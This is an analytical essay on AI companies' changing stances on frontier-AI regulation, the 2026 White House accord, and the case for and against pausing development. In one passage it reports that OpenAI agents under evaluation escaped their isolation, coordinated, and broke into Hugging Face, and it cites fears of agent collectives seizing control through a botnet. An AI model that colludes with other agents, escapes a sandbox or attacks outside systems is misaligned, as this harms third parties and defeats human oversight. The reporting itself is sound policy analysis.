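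On 1 November, Axios reported that OpenAI would propose "speed limits", mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, right after the midterm elections. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a version of the proposal on 22 November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wanted developers to commit to shared capability limits and not cross them until they could monitor and understand their models better. He did not specify an initial limit or a date.

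Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* summarises two of its principles. One calls for shared limits, which could change over time, on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The other would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. So OpenAI did publish its speed limits after the election, but as principles for common standards. The post leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) pointed out. It doesn't settle preemption either, since there is no bill.

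OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. According to InfoCom, Pachocki conceded that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI published its own scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

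### The six companies' positions

Some of these positions are far from the ones the companies held in 2025. In March of that year, OpenAI urged the federal government to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). Anthropic's position has changed less. In June 2025, Amodei called the proposed ten-year ban on state laws "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

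| Company | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Asks for federal law to override state AI laws |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | Endorses compulsory audits in Illinois |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Asks Congress for mandatory rules and endorses four California bills |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Proposes common capability limits without saying who would enforce them |
| Anthropic | June 2025 | Opposes the ban on state laws and wants a federal transparency standard |
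| Anthropic | June 2026 | Wants the government to be able to block dangerous models |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | Circulates a bill that would override some state safety rules |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Wants a federal floor, with states free to go further in most areas |
| Google | March 2025 | Asks for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models |
| Google | July 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposes an industry-funded standards body |
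| Meta | June 2024 | Opposes SB 1047, especially its liability rules |
| Meta | September 2026 | Signs the voluntary White House accord |
| xAI | August 2024 | Elon Musk says California should probably pass SB 1047 |
| xAI | July 2026 | Musk praises Hassabis's proposal |
| xAI | September 2026 | Signs the accord |
| Nvidia | September 2026 | Signs the accord |

Hassabis bases his proposal on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. According to Axios, reviews before release would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model.

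There is much less evidence on Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested in December that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes meaningful regulation of his business (CityNews), but she is one of his sharpest critics. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so most frontier safety duties would fall on its customers. Those duties could still affect Nvidia's sales, since a customer that trains fewer models may buy fewer chips.

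### The White House accord

The leaders of all six companies signed the accord with Trump on 29 September. It focuses on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves room for later regulation. The Associated Press reported that it also provides for a board committee at each company and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

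The accord has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor or ignored the findings could not be fined under it or ordered by a court to comply. The company can also look for a lenient auditor. Signing may still have some indirect effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue businesses that deceive consumers, and a company that falsely claimed to be keeping the accord would risk such action. Illinois's audit law will be much firmer from 2028, when the state can fine a developer that skips its audit.

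OpenAI signed the accord three weeks after Lehane wrote that the situation demanded more than voluntary commitments. The two positions are consistent, since a company can adopt voluntary measures while it waits for a law. Altman had said in mid-September that he welcomed a federal framework but that laboratories needn't wait for legislation to start work, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The accord could still make a law less likely if Congress took it as a reason to wait. Trump considers existing law enforcement and courts sufficient.

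### What the possible explanations predict

Observers have offered several reasons for the change, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Timing | Content | When a bill is close to passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence of danger | The company changes after incidents or alarming test results | Rules address the failures that occurred | It supports the bill even at a real cost to itself |
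| Public hostility and a new Congress | It changes as opinion hardens or an election approaches | Proposals are popular and may be vague | Its support weakens if the pressure eases |
| Choosing the regulator | It changes once some regulation looks likely | Power goes to bodies it trusts, with limits on others | It backs a mild bill to stop a stricter one |
| Regulatory capture | It changes when smaller rivals threaten it | Costs are fixed and hard for small companies to bear | It lobbies to extend the duties to rivals |

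Readers can already check when the companies asked for rules and much of what they asked for. They mostly can't check how the companies act when a bill is close to passing, because no federal frontier safety bill has got that far, so for now that evidence comes from the states. More than one of the explanations can also be true at once, since an executive who is frightened of the risks may still prefer a regulator who is easy to deal with.

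### New evidence and the Hugging Face breach

The breach at Hugging Face is the most dramatic new evidence, but it came too late to explain much of the shift. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By then Amodei had proposed an FAA for AI, OpenAI had endorsed audits in Illinois, and Hassabis had published his plan.

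OpenAI happened to publish a policy statement on 15 July, the day before the disclosure, so readers can compare its position before and after. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) already supported independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. But he warned of "policy creep" if states went beyond a few common elements, and thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

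Eight weeks later, he endorsed SB 813, which would have California designate organisations to make such assessments, though he still preferred a federal system. He also wanted developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and to promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into "during development or evaluation". This notification duty would cover models still in testing, whereas the reporting duty in OpenAI's June blueprint might not have.

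That is good evidence that the breach influenced what OpenAI asked for, even though Lehane's September post doesn't mention Hugging Face. He cited the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by Pachocki. Amodei explicitly said in September that the breach and the growing use of AI to build its successors had hardened his position, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

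Anthropic's June proposal followed the relevant evidence, Mythos, which had made cyberattacks an immediate concern. The proposal covered cyberattacks, but also biological weapons and loss of control, where Amodei expected serious risks soon, so he was relying partly on a forecast.

If danger were the companies' only reason for asking for rules, they should become steadily more willing to accept the burdens of regulation. OpenAI's record is mixed. In October Altman told Politico that the world would have to accept some bad consequences in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed fundamentally on regulation (Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026)).

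### Public hostility and the election

The public had grown hostile to AI before most of these proposals appeared. Amodei wrote in June of a "remarkable public backlash" that had made policymakers more open to action. He said people were worried because the risks were real, and rejected the view that AI merely needed better marketing. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

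OpenAI took the election into account. Axios reported that its policy team had been holding proposals since August to release right after the vote, in an attempt to get "in sync with the new Washington". Lehane replied that the urgency came from rapidly advancing capabilities. The plan is strong evidence that the election influenced when OpenAI spoke, but weaker evidence of why it held its views. Meta was also strengthening its ties with Democrats before the vote, which a company might do regardless of its views on the risks.

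OpenAI's September request is harder to interpret. Lehane wanted Congress to legislate before it adjourned in December, while Republicans still controlled both chambers. That deadline would suit a company frightened by its own models, but also one that expected Democrats to win and preferred a milder law from the outgoing majority.

After the Democrats won, OpenAI became less definite about government enforcement, the opposite of what one would expect if it were trying to please the new majority. But Trump can still veto bills and opposes restrictions, so OpenAI may have wanted wording that neither side would object to.

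Anthropic's position on state law fits the political explanation better. In October, before the election, its draft would have overridden state rules on audits and incidents. By the end of November, when Democrats were about to take over and Representative Trahan was already proposing a federal minimum that states could exceed, Amodei wanted such a minimum too. But he had also defended the states' powers in 2025, when Republicans held the White House and Congress, so the October draft looks more like an exception to his usual position.

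If politics is the main cause, the companies' support for regulation should weaken when voters lose interest or Congress looks unlikely to act. The new Congress begins in January 2027, and their public statements that year will be a first test.

### Choosing the regulator

A company that expects to be regulated anyway can try to influence who writes and enforces the rules. By the summer of 2026, companies had reason to expect some form of control, because the government had restricted access to Anthropic's Fable and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without any new law. A company may prefer a regulator with published procedures to a government letter that takes its model off the market overnight.

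Amodei's June proposal came out two days before the Fable order, so the order can't have prompted it. The order may explain why the October draft required a judge's approval, when the June framework had listed court enforcement as only one of several options. Anthropic had an obvious interest in preventing another such order, but so would any company subject to arbitrary decisions.

The company leaders also favour different regulators. The body Hassabis favours would get its money from the industry it supervised, as FINRA does. Altman proposed a US-led international forum. OpenAI prefers federal testing, which better-qualified people might carry out, but the developer would still make the final decision if the testing centre couldn't block a model. Even proposing perplexity as a measure gives OpenAI some influence, because the company that proposes a measure usually understands it best.

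OpenAI has followed a similar approach in the states. In May, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* described an effort to get state legislatures to pass AI safety laws that "the industry can live with". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has criticised OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised that the company had backed Illinois's compulsory audits. That backing suggests OpenAI wanted more than the mildest possible rules, since it could have supported only the transparency laws in California and New York.

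Massachusetts is a better test because legislators there are still considering a bill. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI supported the bill's provision for independent audits. Unless the company changed its position, that conflicts with Alex Bores's claim that OpenAI had worked against such audits there. Any amendments OpenAI proposed would help settle whether it had.

In September, frontier developers were giving congressional staff comments on an unpublished Senate draft, Semafor reported. Those comments would show which enforcement powers the companies accepted and which they tried to remove. Without them, OpenAI's public promise to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" is hard to test, because OpenAI decides which legislation meets that standard.

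### Regulatory capture and the cost to rivals

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can do things that a company can't, such as forbidding newcomers or fixing prices. Established companies want those favours and can offer politicians the votes and money they need. One of Stigler's examples was American aviation, where the federal board that licensed airlines had not let in a new major carrier since 1938. He objected to the board's control over which airlines could operate, not to safety checks on aircraft, so his argument is a stronger objection to AI licensing that limits entry than to tests of finished models.

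A safety rule can help large companies even if it doesn't ban newcomers, because the cost of complying can be a bigger burden for smaller rivals. If audits, tests and legal work cost every covered developer $30 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue, but 5 per cent for a rival with $600 million. If the rival gives up and a third of its sales go to the large company, the large company gains $200 million in revenue. At a 20 per cent profit margin, that adds $40 million in profit, which is $10 million more than the rule costs it.

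Supporters of the current bills reply that thresholds exempt small developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the duties in the state laws and the federal draft apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to developers above a revenue threshold. Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower, but a developer must also exceed its threshold for revenue or research spending. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have no duties under these rules.

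This answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but it doesn't help the $600 million rival. A company that grew past the $500 million line would immediately face the full $30 million, about 6 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic's spending test would also cover a newcomer that had no sales but spent more than $1 billion a year on research. That makes sense for safety, since such a company could build a dangerous model, but it is also the kind of company most likely to challenge the leaders. Legislators could reduce the problem by raising the duties gradually with size, as the FRONTIER Act does by requiring licensed verifiers only for the largest developers.

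The timing gives some support to the regulatory capture explanation. The large American companies made most of their proposals in the summer of 2026, when cheap open models, many of them Chinese, were catching up. But OpenAI's request fits that explanation poorly. Lehane asked that frontier safety policy not become a way to restrict open models, while acknowledging that they compete on cost. A company using regulation to get rid of cheap competitors would be unlikely to ask for that.

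Regulatory capture also does not easily explain the earlier opposition. SB 1047's fixed costs would have been a smaller burden for Google than for a new competitor, yet Google and OpenAI both opposed the bill. If large companies generally welcomed rules that hurt smaller ones, they should have supported it. They may instead seek an advantage in particular clauses once they think a law is coming.

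In its June framework, Anthropic suggested that a government agency rate evaluators and assign them to developers at random, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient ones. Press accounts of the October draft mention neither ratings nor random assignment. If random assignment appears in a serious bill, the large developers will have to decide whether to defend it or try to remove it.

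## How company opposition shapes the campaign for a pause

Campaigners for a pause in AI development are asking for far more than the rules companies have already fought. Trade groups kept lobbying against California's SB 53 even after its author dropped liability from the bill. A Utah bill that would have required little more than safety plans and incident reports died after the White House opposed it. Some people who fear a catastrophe conclude that they should ask for less so that they win something. Others think modest requests meet so much resistance that they might as well ask for a pause. Campaigners can also bypass legislatures and press each company to promise to pause if its competitors verifiably do the same.

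### What modest requests have won

Campaigns for measures weaker than a pause have produced laws. California enacted SB 53 a year after Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own. The industry resisted some of these bills too, but not hard enough to stop them.

However, none of these laws lets an official halt a dangerous training run, and their own sponsors now want more. On 4 September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind the three state laws made their request to the frontier developers, although they are legislators themselves. They wrote in an open letter that coordinated efforts to slow frontier development were probably "the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

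Publicly supporting a pause may make modest bills harder to pass, because opponents can say that the people behind a reporting rule really want to give up America's lead in AI. But moderation offers limited protection. Opponents of SB 1047, which didn't include a pause, still warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

### Full and partial pauses

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The proposed ban has no end date, and someone would have to judge whether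 scientists agreed before it could be lifted, whereas the 2023 pause could have ended after six months even if nobody had learned anything.

Holden Karnofsky described a broader pause in *We're Not Ready* (2023), written before he joined Anthropic. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop making general improvements to AI, building more of the chips that large training runs need, and looking for better training algorithms. Developers could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would stop again before the risk grew. He thought this cycle might reasonably last for decades. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

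But Karnofsky feared that campaigning for a full pause would produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Or a law might ban large training runs while developers kept improving their methods and factories kept making chips. When such a ban ended, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. At the slow end of the estimates Peter Barnett collected, the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, developers would return to large runs after a two-year ban with methods nine times as efficient. That may overstate the jump, since researchers would find it harder to improve methods they couldn't test at full scale.

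Karnofsky was open to some partial pauses. He thought a US law against training runs larger than those at the time would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without international enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the threat. He thought an executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next president was likely to overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

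### Leicht's case against a pause

Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He wrote it in 2026, a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres.

Leicht thinks AI is developing under better conditions than anyone could reasonably have expected. Frontier models need so much computing power that governments can track who builds them. Several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If America stopped alone, the chips, money and researchers would eventually move to another country, perhaps an autocracy. Pause advocates want a treaty to prevent this, but a single country could undermine it by inviting the developers in. Congress could also pass a domestic ban long before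 diplomats finished a treaty, and politicians facing an election would probably choose the faster option. Leicht therefore expects a unilateral pause, which he considers worse than no pause at all.

He also doubts that the people who fear extinction would control the details. Their allies worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and nearly all of these causes have bigger lobbies than extinction risk does. The alliance behind a national walkout on 20 October 2026 fits his description. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner groups, including Stop the AI Race but also a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. Such an alliance can easily agree to oppose preemption, but would find it harder to agree on which training runs to ban and for how long.

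Some pause supporters reply that an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable, which is known as the radical flank effect. They say, for example, that Extinction Rebellion, a protest group that wanted Britain to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2025, helped bring a 2050 target into the mainstream. Leicht answers that AI has no moderates waiting to propose a gentler pause. Within hours of the data centre bill, moderate Democrats were calling the idea "idiocy" and "China First".

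Events since then partly contradict Leicht. By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to slow frontier development. This is a milder version of the campaigners' demand, though the campaigners may not have influenced them. But Leicht also predicted that moderates would condemn a pause to make their own proposals look balanced. On 30 November Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

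Dean Ball, another critic of a unilateral pause, now works at OpenAI. According to Leicht, Ball has argued that such a pause would have unacceptable consequences for Americans' rights and liberties. But in September Ball wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act" (Axios).

### Good policy, bad politics

Some people make a milder objection, that a pause would be good policy but is a bad slogan. They would rather demand that companies prove a very large model safe before releasing it. If nobody can prove it, the rule keeps the model off the market without anyone having to campaign for a pause. However, the developer could still train the model and use it internally, so the rule wouldn't prevent an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. It's also unclear whether softer slogans work better, since the opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified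 crops rejected those technologies outright and won much of what they wanted.

Regulation, the milder demand, was somewhat more popular than a pause in 2023, but a pause already had majority support. A survey of Americans that year estimated that 51 per cent would support a pause on AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it. In the same survey, 70 per cent wanted regulation like the Food and Drug Administration's, and 21 per cent did not. YouGov's polls worded the question about a pause differently and found 58 to 61 per cent in favour.

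More recent polls cover different questions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute said that 64 per cent agreed with its position on superintelligence and only 5 per cent supported the status quo. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its figures call for more caution than a neutral pollster's. In September 2026 AP-NORC found that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but people can think that and still oppose a halt. The published figures also don't show how many people would support a pause if it let China take the lead or lowered the value of their pensions. Opponents would surely raise both points, and some support would probably disappear.

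### Pausing now or saving the pause for later

Many people who think AI development will need a pause at some point want to wait until models are more advanced. Safety researchers could learn more from those models than from today's, and could use them to speed up their work. Political support may also be limited. If politicians will agree to a pause of only a few months, campaigners shouldn't use it early, and a pause that later looks unnecessary could turn the public against another.

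Those who want to pause as soon as possible reply that nobody can stop at the last safe moment. A developer would have to know that its present model was safe and that the next one wouldn't be, and Anthropic's ambiguous biological tests show that developers are far from being able to know this. A pause also takes time to put into effect, and the models keep improving in the meantime. Supporters of an early pause also think that a first pause would make a second one easier, because officials would already have set up the institutions and procedures, and voters would have seen that stopping was possible.

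The two sides disagree mainly about how much more valuable a late pause would be, and how an early pause would affect the chances of a late one. Suppose a pause today is worth 1, and a pause just before AGI is worth 3 but has only a 40 per cent chance of happening in time. Waiting is worth 1.2 on average. Pausing now is worth 1, plus the value of any remaining chance of a later pause. Even if a backlash cut that chance to 10 per cent, the total would be 1.3, slightly better than waiting. But if the late pause is worth 10, waiting is worth 4, and pausing now is better only if the chance of a later pause stays above 30 per cent. These numbers are made up and leave out the downsides of pausing.

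The idea of limited credit fits a company or country that pauses alone, because it can use up its lead over competitors only once. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause by all American developers would use up 23 per cent of a six-month lead, or 12 per cent of a one-year lead. In an international pause that everyone obeys, no competitor catches up, so the length of the lead doesn't limit how long the pause can last.

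The government acted quickly against Anthropic's Fable model, and some people infer that it could also stop development quickly after a frightening incident. But the order left Anthropic free to train its next model. A ban on releases alone may even do harm, because outside researchers can't examine systems that the company keeps using internally. An agreement with China would take far longer than a domestic halt, since the governments would have to negotiate, might fail at the first attempt, and would then have to choose a starting date that could be years away. Someone who thinks a rough domestic halt would achieve most of the benefit can therefore be more relaxed about timing than someone who thinks only a treaty would work.

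A badly designed pause could also discredit the idea of pausing. If America paused alone while the immediate risk was low, Chinese developers might catch up, and the industry could fairly say that the pause had achieved little. The evidence from Covid-19 is mixed. Governments learned to develop and distribute vaccines very quickly, but the restrictions also produced an organised opposition that might resist future restrictions more effectively.

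Opponents also fear a pause that never ends. They point to nuclear power and say that a regulator responsible for preventing accidents gains nothing by letting a technology go ahead. Karnofsky's answer was to resume development when the risk was negligible, but an official would still have to decide when that was. Congress could make a pause expire unless it voted for an extension, but the pause might then end before anyone had solved the safety problem.

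By September 2026, Amodei had come to think that the industry should slow down and that current models were extremely valuable for safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception or loss of control. He compared studying those problems in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karnofsky, however, had written in 2023 that people could already learn "a huge amount" from existing models. They also disagreed about the danger, since Karnofsky couldn't rule out that slightly larger models would be catastrophic.

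### Promises that depend on competitors

In the two-company game, a company may be willing to slow down only if its competitor does too. A conditional pause is meant to use that willingness. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper on the idea, describes four versions. The weakest is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In a stricter version, developers agree on the conditions under which they will pause. In another, they let one auditor test all their models, and they all stop if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

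The companies' 2026 statements mostly do not amount to even a joint agreement, because no published text commits several companies to stop under the same conditions.

| Date | Who | What they offered or asked for | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | It would probably slow down or pause for a time | Other developers verifiably do the same |
| 28 July | Employees of several companies | US support for tools to slow development | None, since they promised no slowdown |
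| 12 September | Amodei | Independent evaluators inside Anthropic | None |
| 12 September | Amodei | Shared limits on the speed of progress | Other companies take part, with government help |
| 12 September | Altman | Independent evaluators inside OpenAI | None |
| 30 November | Amodei | A delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic | None, but Anthropic decides when it ends |

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It made the call in a June publication, where it also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Around the same time, OpenAI wrote that it expected coordination, including slowing frontier development, to become more important.

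The Tech Trenches essay *Same Song, New Ticker* calls Anthropic's conditional promise "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor will always refuse. That criticism is fair if the condition covers every competitor. The promise would mean more if Anthropic named the companies that had to show restraint and the evidence it would accept that they had done so. Campaigners could then pressure those companies and tell when the condition had been met.

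### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* lists Amodei and other senior people among the signatories. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 in all, signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed.

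The signatories of the open letter, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Someone who thought AI should continue at full speed for now could sign it as a precaution. The cautious wording probably attracted more signatures, but campaigners can't count them all as support for a pause.

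The letter is also weak evidence of a staff rebellion, because Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

There was less agreement on what to do with the extra time. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes a commenter who found the letter's aims vague and proposed more specific ones, including better interpretability (methods for understanding what happens inside a model), more practice for independent auditors, and a large effort to automate alignment research. A list like this would make it easier to decide when to end a pause.

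### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment.

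Amodei's plan starts with independent evaluators who work inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with governments helping them deal with antitrust law. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify them. Anthropic committed only to the evaluator part of the plan. Amodei stressed that "pacing" didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

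Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators at OpenAI too. The next day he said that laboratories needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Campaigners can hold him to this, since OpenAI will now find it harder to blame a missing law if it does nothing. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call to slow down, but a few days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to. He mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

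Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, questioned Amodei's motives. In China, the Global Times newspaper described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The companies in Amodei's proposal might agree among themselves without either government, but the global step he proposes needs both.

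Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. A leading company can benefit from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Karpf's main question was whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei's evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises, but the companies would still choose the limits unless a government set them instead.

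The companies want assurances before they slow down, but Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks America should slow down first in order to get them. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have America resume, but only as fast as it had to. His plan depends on Chinese leaders seeing a pause as a sign of good faith rather than an opportunity to catch up.

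### Did protesters cause the companies' statements?

The organisers of a march planned for 11 July 2026 said they expected more than 110 people at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wanted the three chief executives to promise publicly to pause if the others did. They also claimed that an earlier protest had influenced Anthropic and OpenAI. Their evidence was that both companies had published their statements about slowing down soon afterwards. They said they had other reasons to think the protest had influenced OpenAI, but couldn't yet make them public.

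The order of events is compatible with this claim but doesn't show that it's true. Anthropic had other obvious reasons to speak in June, since its Mythos model had found serious security flaws in widely used software that spring and Claude was writing most of the company's code. The march in July came too late to explain the June statements. The march's effect is almost impossible to isolate, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Outsiders also can't weigh evidence that the organisers keep private.

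The organisers make a more specific claim about Hassabis. After a hunger strike aimed at Google DeepMind, the journalist Emily Chang asked him the protesters' question, whether he would pause if everyone else did, and he answered. The protesters may well have brought the question to public attention, although Chang might have thought of it herself. Even if they did, getting a chief executive to answer a question is easier than changing what the company does.

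Pressure from staff may have more effect than public protest. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. This account makes Anthropic look good, but Greg Brockman's cancelled donation to Leading the Future is some independent evidence that staff have influence.

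By the autumn the protesters were turning more to governments and courts. At a rally at OpenAI's headquarters during the 20 October walkout, activists wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and action from Congress (KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026)). On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Two days later, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's offices to demand a treaty between America and China against superintelligence (enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*). Around 100 people protested at Anthropic on 19 November, the day its shares began trading (Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026)).

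These crowds were small compared with the majorities in polls. Most people who dislike AI apparently don't care enough to march, or don't think it would help. If that changes, politicians will have a stronger reason to act than any company statement gives them.

### Regulating later and verifying now

Campaigners often accept modest rules because they expect stricter ones later. Leicht's alternative to a pause follows this pattern. Governments would first require transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and hire people who can use the information. They would then build a supervised market for independent assessors, and finally fix whatever problems the assessors found. He thinks this could be in place within months to years.

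If the mootness argument is right and regulation loses force as AGI approaches, the stricter rules in the last stage of Leicht's plan might come too late to do much. Campaigners should therefore value a modest bill for its immediate effects and for whether it builds something a later pause would need. A duty to publish a safety plan would do little to help enforce a pause, but evaluators who can see training schedules, or reliable records of how a company uses its chips, would help much more.

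Preparation matters even to people who think the government could act immediately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting the risk that each company may create, as measured by independent assessors. Before they could enforce the limit, the assessors would need to be able to tell which uses of AI were automating AI research. One example in the proposal is a limit of 1 per cent existential risk a month. That would add up to about 11 per cent over a year, so the figure is better read as an illustration of how such a rule would work than as a tolerable level of danger.

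The same organisation claims that the government could already make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation. A reader objected that no law allows this (AI Futures Project). The Fable order shows that officials can apply an old law broadly to restrict access to a finished model, but it's less clear that they could use one to stop training. Campaigners therefore have reason to seek legal authority as well as technical tools before an emergency.

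Anthropic's six-week delay is hard for outsiders to verify. According to Tech Trenches, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But Anthropic alone will judge when its safeguards are good enough. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January (UA.News).

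Anthropic has also promised that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. The company decides which projects qualify for the exemption, so an outsider would need to see individual projects to know whether it was keeping the promise. An evaluator with an employee's access could check both the projects and the dates of a training run. Checking short delays like this would give competitors some practice before they had to trust one another in a longer pause.

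Checking on another country is harder and would require the kind of chip and data centre inspections that Barnett proposes. These preparations would be useful whether a pause came next year or in five years, and they would also fit Leicht's plan for independent assessment.

Companies could also use the lack of verification as an excuse to keep building. The employees wrote in "Pacing the Frontier" that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. That may be true, but a company could repeat it every year. Campaigners who support work on verification could therefore ask for a deadline for that work, and ask each company to state in advance what evidence of its competitors' restraint would be enough for it to stop.
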